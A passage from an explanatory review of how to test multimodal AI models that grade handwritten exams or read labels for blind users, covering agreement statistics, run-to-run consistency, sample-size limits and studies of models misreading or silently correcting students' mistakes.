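| InternVL3 8B, trained | 0.707 | 0.448 | 60.1% |
| Pixtral 12B, untrained | 0.483 | 0.718 | 32.0% |
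| Pixtral 12B, trained | 0.659 | 0.511 | 55.7% |

The two lecturers had a kappa of 0.592 with each other, and the three human pairs averaged 0.551. The best single model reached 0.727, but it had been trained on 1,483 of this examiner's marks, while the lecturers had only the rubric, the question and a reference answer. Untrained models given the same materials as the lecturers performed about as well as them. Nearly all of the trained model's advantage therefore came from learning one person's marking habits, as Tonmoy and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the increase in exact agreement may even come from learning which fractions of a mark the examiner tends to give.

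The choice of measure also changes which system looks best. A combination of the three trained models had a kappa of 0.732, slightly higher than that of Qwen2.5-VL alone, but matched the examiner exactly on only 52.6% of criteria.

To measure consistency, Tonmoy and colleagues had each trained model mark the 291 criteria five times at a temperature of 0.7. InternVL3 had the highest intraclass correlation, 0.874, followed by Pixtral with 0.862. Qwen2.5-VL, which agreed best with the examiner, had the lowest, 0.790. Yet the mark changed at least once on 50.2% of criteria for InternVL3, 63.6% for Pixtral and 58.1% for Qwen2.5-VL. The average standard deviation for one criterion was between 0.25 and 0.32 marks, so some of the changes were more than trivial.

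Tonmoy and colleagues recommend turning sampling off for real marks, as they did for the agreement figures in the table. The 50.2–63.6% range describes these models with sampling on, so a school that followed the advice would see far fewer changes. AlGhamdi cites an experiment by Xue and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's self-agreement, on another kappa scale, was 0.985 at a temperature of 0 and 0.750 at a temperature of 1. The more consistent models in that experiment were not more accurate.

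Turning sampling off makes the mark repeatable but doesn't make the decision less borderline. If a model marks an answer five times with sampling on, giving it two marks in three runs and three marks in the other two, it will probably give it two marks every time with sampling off, and the school will no longer see that the decision was close. It can make sense to record marks with sampling off and use a few sampled runs to find answers for a teacher to check.

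The errors also varied widely by subject. Qwen2.5-VL's average bias was only 0.014 marks, but its mean absolute error ranged from 0.125 marks in fisheries to 1.625 in object-oriented programming. The programming figure comes from 20 judgements on one question, so it is weak evidence about programming exams in general. It does show that average bias can be near zero even when the model makes large errors for some students.

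Tonmoy and colleagues also made heat maps showing which parts of the page the model attended to most when it gave a mark. On 30 criteria, they found no statistically significant evidence that hiding those parts changed the mark more than hiding random parts did. A convincing heat map is therefore poor evidence that the mark is right.

### Human disagreement as a baseline

If two qualified lecturers have a kappa of 0.55 with each other, it makes no sense to require 0.95 from a machine, since nobody could reach it. Human marks also contain plain mistakes. When Schaus and Ronval checked cases where Gemini and the official marks differed sharply, they found that examiners had sometimes clicked the wrong box, in some cases giving full marks for a blank answer. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) points out that disagreeing with a mistaken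 human mark lowers the machine's kappa.

However, beating the agreement between two people is easier than it sounds. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, works out how much easier. He treats each human mark as a true score plus a random error, where the true score is the average that a large pool of markers would give. Let ρ₁ be the share of variation in one marker's marks that comes from true scores, and ρ₂ the same share for the average of two markers. If markers are equally strict and equally accurate, then approximately

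kappa between two people = ρ₁

kappa of a human-quality machine with the two-person average = √(ρ₁ρ₂)

kappa of a perfect machine with the two-person average = √ρ₂

The average of two markers' scores contains less random error than either marker's own scores, so it is easier to agree with. On a collection of essays by English learners, agreement averaged 0.501 between two human markers. Agreement with the human average was 0.577 for a machine as good as one human marker and 0.816 for a perfect machine. BERT, an older type of language model, reached 0.538, which is higher than the agreement between the two humans even though BERT was worse than a single human marker. The gaps between the first three figures widen as human marking gets noisier, so comparing a machine's figure with the human pair's overstates the machine's quality most where human marking is least reliable.

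Tonmoy and colleagues compared their models with one examiner, not an average of several, so this advantage doesn't apply. Under Uto's assumptions, a perfect marker would have a kappa of about √0.551 = 0.74 with a single examiner. The trained Qwen2.5-VL reached 0.727, which could mean that it marks almost perfectly or that it copies the examiner's habits. Its training on that examiner's marks makes the second explanation more likely. Comparing its marks with those of the two lecturers, which it wasn't trained on, would help to show which explanation is right.

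Shared human errors are another problem. If every marker gives tidy handwriting a little extra credit, they agree with one another, and a machine that does the same will score well. Uto's formulas assume that markers' errors are independent, and he notes that shared biases would make the formulas invalid.

Testing organisations have rules of thumb for accepting automated scores. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) lists two common ones. The kappa between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70, and it should be less than 0.10 below the kappa between two human markers. The second rule is lenient when human markers agree poorly. If their kappa is 0.55, a machine with a kappa of 0.46 would satisfy it.

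Casabianca and colleagues, who work at the testing organisation ETS, study an alternative that compares the machine with estimated true scores:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against true scores) / (variance of true scores)

A PRMSE of 1 means the machine predicts true scores perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving everyone the average mark. One reported test item had a kappa of 0.86 but a PRMSE of only 0.25, so a machine can meet the usual standards and still predict true scores badly. The drawback of PRMSE is that at least some of the answers need two human marks.

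Newer tests measure directly whether a model could replace one of several people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) estimates the probability that the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen human. *AltRA-Test* (2026) repeatedly replaces one person's judgements with the model's and checks whether agreement within the group falls. Both need several people to judge the same items. Few schools can arrange this for a whole exam, but many could for a sample.

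Human disagreement matters less when blind people ask about printed facts, such as whether a box contains 2.5 mg tablets, because the correct answer doesn't depend on how people read the photo. A tester should compare the model's reading with the box itself, then measure how often sighted volunteers misread the same photos.

### How errors add up

A blind person may read 20 labels in a day. If each reading has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error that day is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. For a 95% chance of an error-free day, the accuracy on each label would have to be about 99.7%.

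Errors often aren't independent, since bad light in a kitchen affects every photo taken there. The average would still be 0.4 errors per day, but the errors would cluster, so a user would have more error-free days and could be badly misled on the others.

The same arithmetic explains why Gemini 3.8 Flash changed about half the totals in the geometry exam despite being so consistent on each criterion. Schaus and Ronval's marking scheme had 28 yes-or-no criteria, and 97.07% of the decisions were the same in all four runs. If the changes were independent, about 43% of scripts (0.9707²⁸) would have no changed decisions. The observed share of unchanged totals was a little higher, at 49.0%, probably because changes tend to cluster on the same scripts and sometimes cancel out.

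Random errors partly cancel when marks are added, so a total is proportionally more accurate than its parts, but systematic errors add up. If an exam has 20 criteria with a typical random error of 0.3 marks on each, the typical error in the total is 0.3 × √20, or about 1.3 marks, not 20 × 0.3, or 6. A model that awards 0.1 marks too many on every criterion, however, gives each student two extra marks.

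### What a clean test proves

A developer might test an app on 100 medicine labels, find no errors and call it safe. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of a clean result would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test can't comfortably rule out a rate of 3%. In general, when a test of n independent cases finds no errors, the highest error rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

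1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To show that an app misreads fewer than one dose in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 readings without a single mistake.

The usual formula for a margin of error uses √[p(1 − p)/n], where p is the observed accuracy and n is the number of test items. When p is 100%, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the model never makes mistakes. *Position* (2025), a paper on small AI tests, recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. For 100 correct readings out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 0 to 3.7%.

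Running the model five times on the same 100 labels measures its consistency but doesn't increase the sample to 500. Likewise, the 291 criteria that Tonmoy and colleagues tested came from only 72 answers, and one illegible page can spoil the results for four criteria. They note that their margins of error don't account for this dependence, so the real margins are probably wider.

These limits also assume that the test photos resemble the ones people will take.

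### Testing without an answer key

Someone choosing an app for a blind relative won't have thousands of photos with checked answers. Islam, Reza and colleagues (2025) built *IKIWISI* ("I know it when I see it") for sighted companions who lack such data. The user picks a video of a street and up to 16 objects, such as a car or a white cane. The tool shows a grid with a row for each object and a column for each of up to 16 frames. A cell is green if the model reports the object in that frame and red if it doesn't.

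If the model reports a car in one frame but not the next, the car's row flickers, which suggests that the model is guessing. Users can also add "spy objects" that they know are absent, such as snow in a summer street. Any green cell in a spy object's row is a hallucination, which users can spot without an answer key.

Without knowing which was which, fifteen sighted participants gave 375 ratings to five systems: GPV-1, BLIP, GPT-4V, a coin-tosser and a set of correct answers presented as a model. On a scale from 0 to 1, adjusted for each person's rating habits, the median rating was 0.32 for the coin-tosser and 0.73 for the correct answers. The three real models' ratings rose with a standard accuracy score (R² = 0.90), but three models are too few to establish a trend. The models are also several years old, and most of the participants were graduate students.

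The participants rarely checked every cell. They took a solid green or red row as a good sign, often after looking at one or two frames. The method therefore exposes random errors well but systematic ones poorly. If a model mistakes the same drain cover for tactile paving in every frame, it produces a solid row that looks reliable even though every answer is wrong.

Schools could adapt the spy object by adding a few blank pages, or answers to a different question, to a batch of scripts. It would be a warning if the model gave these any marks, though a model that gave them none could still misjudge ordinary answers.

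### A test protocol for marking

A school should start with a random sample of its own scripts, scanned as it would in practice, with the messy ones left in. Two teachers mark the sample independently, without seeing the model's marks. If the model has learned from one teacher's marks, at least one of the two markers should be a different teacher.

The model then marks the sample at least five times, with the same settings the school plans to use. The school should compare the model's exact agreement, mean absolute error, bias and kappa with the same figures for the two teachers. It should also check how often repeated runs give exactly the same criterion marks and totals. Rescanning some scripts would show whether marks depend on the scan.

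Averages should be broken down by question type, legibility and student group, such as students writing in a second language. Tonmoy and colleagues compared results across subjects and question types but not across student groups, so their study can't show whether the models were fair to different groups. Results from small groups should be read cautiously, because a model that makes no errors on 30 answers could still have a true error rate of almost 10%.

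A half-mark error may change nothing in the middle of a grade band but can lose a student a university place at a grade boundary. Counting the students whose grade or pass result differs between runs of the model, or between the model and the teachers, therefore reflects the harm more closely than averaging the differences in marks.

The school should keep the sample and mark it again after every change to the model, the prompt or the scanner. It should compare the results answer by answer, because the average can stay the same even when there are new errors.

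### A test protocol for visual assistance

The photos should come from blind and low-vision people using their own phones at home, with their consent, and should include blurred and badly framed ones. The questions should be the ones these people actually asked. *BLaVe-CoT* (2025) notes that questions about images often have several valid answers, so the answer key has to accept more than one wording and sometimes more than one object.

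*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with blind and low-vision people, offers a usable scoring scheme. The researchers first decided whether each photo contained enough evidence to answer the question, then sorted the answers into categories such as correct, partially incorrect and ignored. A model ignores the question if, for example, it is asked what colour a wave is and replies only that the wave looks powerful. If the photo doesn't contain enough evidence, the model should decline to answer or ask for another photo, and a lucky guess shouldn't earn credit.

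A tester should run each photo several times, then repeat the test with the photo slightly tilted, with a tighter crop and with the question reworded. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to wording by dividing accuracy on reworded requests by accuracy on the originals. That ratio can miss most of the instability, as it would have in the greyscale test by Zhou and colleagues, so the tester should also count how many answers change.

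Subgroups might include people with no sight and people with low vision, different languages, and different tasks, such as reading labels or finding objects.

Weighting errors by harm is essential here, and the choice of weights can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one app makes 30 errors in 1,000 answers, all about the colour of clothes, and another makes ten, five about colour and five about medicine doses. The second is more accurate. If a wrong colour counts 1 and a wrong dose counts 100, the first app scores 30 and the second 505, where lower is better. Rabanser and colleagues use a much narrower scale, with 0.25 for low severity and 1 for high. On that scale the first app scores 7.5 and the second 6.25, so the app that gets doses wrong ranks higher.

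*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, which is when averages are most misleading. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score. Testers can do the same by agreeing with blind users on how to weight errors before the test and by reporting wrong doses, missed allergens and missed hazards as separate counts.

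App makers can change the model without notice, so a developer or a blind people's organisation could test the app on the same set of photos every month, rather than only after announced updates. They could record the date, the app version and, where the company discloses it, the model.

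## Errors in reading students' handwriting

A model has to work out what the student wrote before it can grade the answer. If it misreads a single digit, the student can lose a mark or gain an undeserved one, even if the model applies the marking scheme perfectly.

### Transcribing first or grading from the image

Some systems read the handwriting in a separate step before grading it. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. Software cuts each page into regions, GPT-4.1 mini converts the handwriting in each region into LaTeX (a typed notation for mathematics), and a language model grades the LaTeX against a reference solution and a rubric.

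The alternative is to grade directly from the image, as Schaus and Ronval did with the Belgian entrance exam. For each question, Gemini 3.8 Flash received the rubric and an image of the printed question and the student's answer. It returned a yes or no for each criterion, a justification for the examiner and feedback for the student. Ordinary software then added up the marks. Across 1,752 scripts in four subjects, the totals differed from the human ones by an average of 4.7% to 7.1% of the maximum mark. Song, Oh and Kim, in *Image-native automated scoring of handwritten mathematical responses*, also report close agreement between human markers and a model that graded calculus answers directly from images.

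Transcription loses whatever doesn't fit into lines of text. Schaus and Ronval give geometric drawings, sign tables and page layout as examples. Crossed-out work can also cause errors. If the transcriber copies a deleted line without marking it as deleted, the grader sees two answers, and if it drops a line the student meant to keep, the grader never sees it.

Grading from the image preserves all of this, but the model can still misread it. When Claude Opus 4.6 marked the computer graphics exams, AlGhamdi found that its grading was least reliable on drawing questions by three of four measures. The model also had trouble identifying a student's final choice when the student had changed a multiple-choice answer. The system in *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) converts the teacher's scanned reference solution into a text summary, so the grading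 model receives any diagram in it only as words.

A teacher can compare a model's transcript with the scan line by line to see whether the model misread the work or misjudged it. The model's justification for a mark may not mention the line it misread, so the recognition error can stay hidden. This can also happen with circuit homework, as discussed further under abstention.

An early comparison, *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (Nath, Bathina and colleagues, 2025), favoured transcribing the handwriting first. It used FERMAT, a test set of 2,244 photographed solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers started with 609 problems for grades 7 to 12 and their correct solutions, had GPT-4o alter the solutions, and checked the results by hand. Most of the changes are mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic, a misused formula, a swapped operator or the wrong units.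 In 340 solutions the change is harmless, such as a renamed variable, to test whether a model reports errors that aren't there. Forty-three people then copied everything out in different inks on different kinds of paper and photographed the pages with their phones.

Nine models were tested on whether they could detect errors in each solution, once from the photo and once from their own transcript of it. The score averages accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, so guessing would score 50%. Using the transcript instead of the photo raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 63% to 67% and Pixtral 124B's from 52% to 59%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 65% to 64%. The gains were larger when the task was to identify the line containing the error, with Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rising from 43% to 56%.

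Those models date from 2024, and none was much better than guessing at spotting errors. With newer models, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, chose a compromise in which the model transcribes and grades in a single request, citing earlier findings that this is more accurate than two separate steps. It also produces a transcript that people can check, while the model can still see the picture. The better design may well depend on the model, so a school would have to try both on its own students' work.

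### Reading errors in two university courses

In May 2026, Levine and colleagues published an analysis of how many marking errors begin with misreading the student's work. They collected 600 submissions to five questions at a large university in the American Midwest. In a numerical methods course, groups of three students photographed their work with a laptop or phone for extra credit. In a dynamics course, students took supervised midterms and captured their work with document cameras. All students could preview and crop their images before submitting them. The researchers compared three models' marks with the instructors' marks on every rubric criterion.

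Gemini 3 Flash did best, with an overall accuracy of 95%.

| Question | Submissions | Criteria | Accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash | Share of its errors due to transcription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in an iterative solver | 55 | 6 | 96% | 92% |
| Steady state of a Markov process | 69 | 7 | 99% | 100% |
| Hessian matrix | 122 | 9 | 99% | 100% |
| Projection of a vector | 242 | 5 | 89% | 71% |
| Motion of a rigid body | 112 | 7 | 93% | 75% |

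Levine and colleagues attribute 87% of the model's errors to transcription. This appears to be the unweighted average of the five questions' percentages in the last column. But well over half of the errors came from the vector question, which had the lowest share due to transcription. Counting every error equally lowers the overall share to about 75%. Reading is still the main problem, but errors of judgement are about twice as common as the 87% figure would imply.

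Accuracy is also lower for whole answers. If errors were independent, 89% accuracy on each of the vector question's five criteria would mean that only 56% of submissions had all five graded correctly. Errors probably cluster in some submissions, which would make the true share higher.

Levine and colleagues describe five kinds of failure. Two are mistakes of judgement, such as giving full credit for an incomplete answer, and belong with the errors in judging students' work. The other three concern reading:

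- **Blur.** Some students had photographed a tablet screen, and even the document cameras produced out-of-focus pictures. The models left out or misread parts of these. Human markers could often infer the rest from what was legible, though the researchers warn that such inferences are subjective and can be wrong.
- **Rotation.** Some pictures were sideways, although the upload page had a tool for turning them.
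- **Hallucinated text.** Models sometimes transcribed work that wasn't on the page, mostly when the picture was blurred or rotated. The invented text sometimes resembled the reference solution.

In one case a model hallucinated a correct final answer and only afterwards stated that the photo was rotated by 90 degrees. Gemini 3 Flash gave credit for unmet criteria 2.5 times as often as it withheld earned credit.

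### How over-correction changes a mark

Suppose a student solving 7x − 4 = 52 writes 7x = 56 and then, by mistake, x = 9. The marking scheme gives one mark for 7x = 56 and one for x = 8, so the answer deserves one mark out of two.

The model transcribes the page from left to right. By the time it reaches the last digit, it has already written "7x = 56" and "x =". Two things now bear on the next token: the shape on the page, which looks like a 9, and the text so far, which makes 8 far more likely. A reader that combined them according to the rules of probability would use

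P(digit | image, text so far) ∝ P(image | digit) × P(digit | text so far)

Suppose the handwriting favours 9 over 8 by four to one, and the algebra favours 8 over 9 by ten to one (both figures are invented). Multiplied together, these odds favour 8 by ten to four. If no other digit is plausible, the model gives 8 a probability of 71%, and the transcript probably ends with x = 8. If so, the grading step awards two marks for a flawless solution, and the feedback doesn't mention the student's slip.

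An ordinary misreading, such as reading the 9 as a 4, would do less damage here because the answer would still be wrong and the total would still be one. A repaired answer also makes sense in context, so a teacher who reads only the transcript has no reason to check the scan.

When a student writes 7x = 56 and then a smudged value for x, the smudge is an 8 in most scripts, so a model that uses the algebra to read unclear digits will read correct work more accurately. A test made up mainly of correct solutions therefore gives higher scores to models that do this, even though the same habit hides students' mistakes.

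### Measuring over-correction

Standard scores for transcription can miss cases where a model corrects a student's mistake instead of copying it. BLEU, a common one, measures how many short sequences of symbols the model's transcript shares with a correct one, so one changed digit in a ten-line solution hardly affects the score. *When VLMs 'Fix' Students* (Seong, Liermann et al., April 2026) proposed a score called PINK, in which a language model grades each transcript against a rubric and takes off points where the transcript has corrected the student.

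Scoring 15 models on FERMAT with the PINK metric produced a considerably different ranking from BLEU's. GPT-4o scored much worse under PINK because it corrected so much of what students had written, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most faithful. Human experts preferred PINK's assessment in 55.0% of cases and BLEU's in 39.5%, so PINK is an improvement but far from a perfect substitute for expert judgement. Both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are now old models.

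FERMAT is limited because the people who wrote out its solutions were copying mistakes they had not made. Their pages vary in handwriting and lighting, but probably contain less crossing out and fewer lines squeezed into the margin than an exam script by a student running out of time.

Counting a model's corrections doesn't show why it makes them. A model that often confuses 3 and 5 will sometimes turn a wrong answer into the right one by accident. In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) separated such accidents from corrections that depend on the arithmetic. They assembled one-line equations from digits that people had written for handwriting-recognition competitions, and made some false by changing one digit. Eight of ten open models transcribed one of these, 85 × 5 = 415, as 85 × 5 = 425. To measure how often each model confused digits when there was no arithmetic to follow, the researchers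 also replaced the operator with a triangle.

The ten open models each read 300 false equations three times. They produced the true equation 431 times in all, while their ordinary confusions predicted about 42. The November 2026 results for commercial models were lower but pointed the same way:

| Model | Readings that gave the true equation (of 900) | Expected from ordinary confusions |
|---|---|---|
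| GPT-6 Luna | 31 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 2.9 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each misread only a little over 1% of false equations, on clean images of a single line. GPT-6.1 Sol misread too few equations to support a firm conclusion.

The open models had much more trouble with photographs of full solutions. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama picked 232 FERMAT solutions in which the planted mistake was a wrong number after an equals sign. Depending on the model, 7% to 32% of the readings contained the correct number instead of the written one. Across all ten models, there were 1,040 such readings, while a control number, as far from the written number as the correct one was, appeared three times. The researchers did not run the commercial models on these photos.

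### Why the model writes the wrong digit

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama found that difficulty reading a handwritten digit explains only part of why models replace it with the arithmetically correct one. They placed the same image of a digit at the end of two equations, one that it made correct and one that required a different digit. When transcribing the whole equation, the models wrote that different digit 2 to 29 percentage points more often for the second equation than for the first. When asked for only the last digit, the difference was at most 4.4 points.

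When asked for the digit first and the equation second, some models sometimes gave the correct digit and then wrote the other digit in the equation in the same reply. Blocking two of the models from using the numbers before the equals sign while they wrote the result reduced repairs from 29.7% to 7.0% in one and from 20.7% to 2.7% in the other. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with the three-legged ostrich, where the right count was often present inside the model but didn't reach the answer.

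The simplest remedy is to tell the model to copy exactly what is written, even if it is wrong. This reduced repairs in all ten open models and eliminated them in two, but Qwen3.5-4B still repaired 6.2% of the false equations. Showing the model one symbol at a time leaves no arithmetic to correct, but it also removes helpful context, and accuracy on true equations dropped by 24 to 85 points. Training on false equations helped somewhat, but without general examples mixed in, it made the models worse at reading other mathematics.

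Four older programs, built only to recognise handwritten mathematics, made 3 repairs in 1,600 readings, where 1.5 would be expected from their ordinary misreadings. A school could run such a program alongside the main model and have a teacher check any digit the two read differently. The study did not test this, and the extra program would add its own misreadings.

Grading from the image doesn't reliably avoid the problem. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama asked only whether the student's answer was correct, Gemma-4-31B accepted 1% of the false equations, Gemma-4-12B 18% and Qwen3.5-4B 54%. All nine models that gave usable answers were better at telling true equations from false ones in typed text.

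### Single letters in a printed table

The strongest case for letting a model read exams unsupervised comes from an exam format with very little to read. In *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (Grabowski, June 2026), students solve multi-step problems on paper but enter each result as a single capital letter in a printed table, and only the letters count toward the grade. The study covered 61 exams with 3,141 letters, all from one university.

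Each model read the tables twice, once from the image alone and once with the expected letters in the prompt. The aim was to reduce false negatives, which are correct answers that the system marks wrong.

| Model | False negatives, image only | False negatives, with solution | Wrong answers accepted, image only | Wrong answers accepted, with solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 52 | 14 | 1 | 11 |
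| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 | 12 | 1 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 137 | 37 | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 144 | 27 | 5 | 80 |
| Grok-4.3 | 239 | 39 | 1 | 193 |

Including the solution in the prompt cut Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's false-negative rate from 2.17% to 0.58% of correct answers. Grabowski converted the points into grades on a sample scale. With the solution in the prompt, three of the 61 exams would have received a slightly worse grade than they deserved and four a better one. Without it, twelve would have received a worse grade.

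The plan is to email every student the marked result so that anyone whose grade suffered can complain. Grabowski counts all three affected exams as caught by this self-review, but that is a projection, because the students did not review these results. The projection is reasonable, since students can quickly see whether the machine read their letter correctly, though some may not open the email or may not want to argue.

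In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly read 229 letters that an older detection program had missed or misread. These included answers next to a crossed-out attempt, letters above or below their cell, and cursive.

Supplying the solution does make models more likely to accept wrong answers, though the size of the effect depends on the model. About 750 of the 3,141 answers were wrong. With the solution in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite accepted 1.5% of them, GPT-5.2 11% and Grok-4.3 26%. Even the best configuration was more likely to pass a wrong answer than to fail a right one. Grabowski considers this acceptable because the student loses nothing. However, where students compete for a limited number of places, an undeserved mark for one student can keep another from getting one. Self-review won't find these errors, because the email asks students to reply only if the mistake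 lowered their grade.

### Applying the result to full solutions

A page of algebra lacks much of what makes the table work. Each cell in the table holds one of 26 letters, which can't be predicted from the letters around it. In a derivation, each line suggests the next, so the model has a hint about the answer even without a supplied solution. All the repairs that Kawakatsu and Ishiyama recorded happened without a supplied solution.

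A reference solution is also a less exact guide to a derivation than to a single letter, because a student may use a different valid method. Levine and colleagues included reference answers in their prompts, and their models sometimes hallucinated text that resembled those answers. They didn't repeat the test without the references, so it's unclear whether the references caused the excess of undeserved credit. The excess is consistent with what happened with the printed tables.

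Transcribing the work in a separate step helps here, because the developer can give the solution to the grading step alone. A model that grades in a single request has the solution while it is reading. Another option is to run the model with and without the solution and have a person check any differences between the two readings. Grabowski judged this not worthwhile for Gemini, because someone would have to review dozens of letters to catch a few errors. With GPT-5.2 or Grok-4.3, there would be far more errors to catch.

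Self-review is also harder with full solutions. A student who gets back only a mark can't tell that the model dropped a minus sign in line four. Levine and colleagues suggest letting students preview the transcript before they submit. In an exam, this could give away the answer if the model silently corrects a student's x = 9 to x = 8. Showing the transcript after the deadline avoids this, but students whose mistakes the model corrected would still have no reason to report the error.

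Before including the solution in the prompt, a school should test the model on scripts with known mistakes, both with and without the solution, and count the wrong lines it accepts each time.

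## Errors in judging students' work

A model can read every symbol correctly and still give the wrong mark. Grading also requires judging how much credit a half-finished argument deserves and whether an unfamiliar method works, and teachers sometimes disagree about both.

### How a rubric becomes a mark

The simplest rubrics are lists of criteria, each worth a fixed number of marks. The mark for a question is then

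S = Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ

where wᵢ is the number of marks for criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 if the marker decides that the student met it and 0 if not. In the Belgian entrance exam, Gemini 3.8 Flash supplied only the ones and zeros. Schaus and Ronval illustrate this with a question worth eight marks, which asks for every solution of sin²(4x) + cos⁴(2x) = 1. The rubric gives two marks for using the double-angle formula, two for factorising, one and a half for solving the first of the two resulting cases, two for solving the second, and half a mark for setting out the full solution.

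The sample answer reaches cos²(2x) = 1/3 but takes only the positive square root, which loses half the solutions in the second case. Gemini withheld the two marks for that case and awarded everything else, for a total of six. A teacher might have given one mark for a case that was half right, but a yes-or-no criterion doesn't allow that unless someone splits it in two. Gemini also awarded the half mark for setting out the solution, although it was incomplete. That criterion requires a clear synthesis and doesn't mention completeness, so another marker could reasonably have withheld the half mark. Wording like this causes some of the disagreements between models and teachers.

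Other exams describe levels of performance and ask the marker to choose one. *CHECK-MAT* (Khrulev, 2025) gives the scheme for a four-mark question in Russia's school-leaving exam, about an equation containing an unknown constant. A justified correct answer earns four marks, an answer that is wrong only at the boundary points earns three, and an otherwise correct solution with a calculation slip earns two. One student did all the main steps correctly but left out one of three intervals when writing the answer. The official mark was two. Five of seven models agreed, but Qwen 2.5 VL 32B gave four. Missing the student's slip doubled the mark under this scheme, whereas with a list of criteria it would have led to a wrong judgment on one criterion.

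### Partial credit and unusual methods

A student who incorrectly expands 3(x − 2) = 12 to 3x − 2 = 12, then correctly rearranges that to 3x = 14, deserves the mark for rearranging. A model that compares each line with the reference solution, which has 3x = 18 at that step, may withhold the mark. To award it, the model has to work out what follows from the student's mistake, because no marking scheme can list the consequences of every possible mistake.

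Another student might divide both sides by 3, write x − 2 = 4 and get x = 6. This solution is correct, but a model that applies the scheme literally would give it two marks out of three because it never expands the bracket.

Schaus and Ronval told their models to accept mathematically equivalent methods. The instruction seems to have worked better for Gemini than for GLM 5.3 Flash, a compact open model. On trigonometry, where problems can often be solved in several valid ways, the correlation with the examiners' totals was 0.92 for Gemini and 0.77 for GLM. The correlations were much closer on geometry, at 0.97 for Gemini and 0.93 for GLM.

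Giving a model a reference solution doesn't reliably improve its grading. In Khrulev's tests, the share of marks that exactly matched the official ones rose from 31% to 43% for Qwen with a reference solution, but fell slightly for OpenAI's o4-mini, from 56% to 54%. Khrulev suggests that models may have trouble comparing the reference with a solution that uses a different method.

### Separating reading from grading

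In *Seeing the Big Picture*, Henkel, Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured reading and grading separately. They used 288 handwritten arithmetic answers from middle-school students in Ghana, 51% of which were wrong. Four models had to report each student's final answer and then say whether it was correct.

If reading set a ceiling on grading, no model could grade more answers correctly than it read. Yet two of the four did. The explanation may be simple. Suppose the correct answer is 24, the student wrote 37, and the model reads 31. The reading is wrong, but the verdict, "incorrect", is right. If a model reads a share r of the answers correctly, judges perfectly what it has read, and misreads right and wrong answers equally often, its grading accuracy should be about

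r + (1 − r) × (share of answers that are wrong)

because a misread wrong answer usually still looks wrong. The last column of this table applies the formula to each model.

| Model | Answers read correctly | Answers graded correctly | Grading accuracy expected with perfect judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 95% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 79% | 93% |
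| Claude 3.5 | 79% | 77% | 90% |

Henkel and colleagues suggest that the first two models used the mathematics to make up for poor reading. Gemini's result doesn't require that explanation, since a model that sometimes misread answers but judged them soundly would do as well. The other three scored below the formula's figure, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 by 13 or 14 points, so they must have misjudged many answers they had read correctly.

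One question asked for the length of a pipe, given that a fifth of it was 3 metres long. The student multiplied 1/5 by 3 and got 3/5, but then wrote 15, which is correct. GPT-4.1 read the 15 but marked it wrong, apparently because the working was faulty, even though the prompt had asked only whether the answer was correct. In an exam that gives marks for method, a teacher would be right to withhold some marks for this answer, so the prompt needs to specify what the marks are for.

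The paper contradicts itself on whether the Claude models mostly accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones, so it is poor evidence about leniency.

Drawings were much harder for the models to grade. Henkel and colleagues gave the same models 150 mathematical drawings by American elementary pupils, such as number lines and shapes, and asked whether each was correct. The models' kappa with the agreed human verdicts ranged from 0.15 to 0.38, and rose to between 0.43 and 0.47 when they also received a person's description of each drawing. Two experienced teachers had a kappa of only 0.45 with each other before a third settled their disagreements.

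Much of the models' difficulty was evidently in seeing what the drawings showed. But the descriptions may have made the task too easy, because the people who wrote them had also graded the drawings and could have mentioned the details that decided their grades.

### Models do worse on work that contains mistakes

The most thorough evidence on judging pupils' mistakes comes from DrawEduMath, a collection of 2,030 images of American pupils' answers to 188 mathematics problems. The pupils drew or wrote their answers on a screen or photographed them on paper. Teachers described each image and wrote questions about it, and language models generated more questions from the descriptions. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released during 2025 on these questions. Three language models then voted on whether each answer matched the teacher's.

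About 79% of the questions are about what is on the page, such as how many triangles the pupil drew. Another 8.5% are about whether the work is correct or what is wrong with it, and the rest are about how the pupil made the image. All 11 models were worse at describing work with mistakes than work without them. They did worst on the questions about correctness and mistakes.

Lucy and colleagues tested several explanations for the first result. Harder problems produce more mistakes and might also be harder to describe, so they compared answers to the same problem. A gap of 5.9 to 10.1 percentage points remained, depending on the model.

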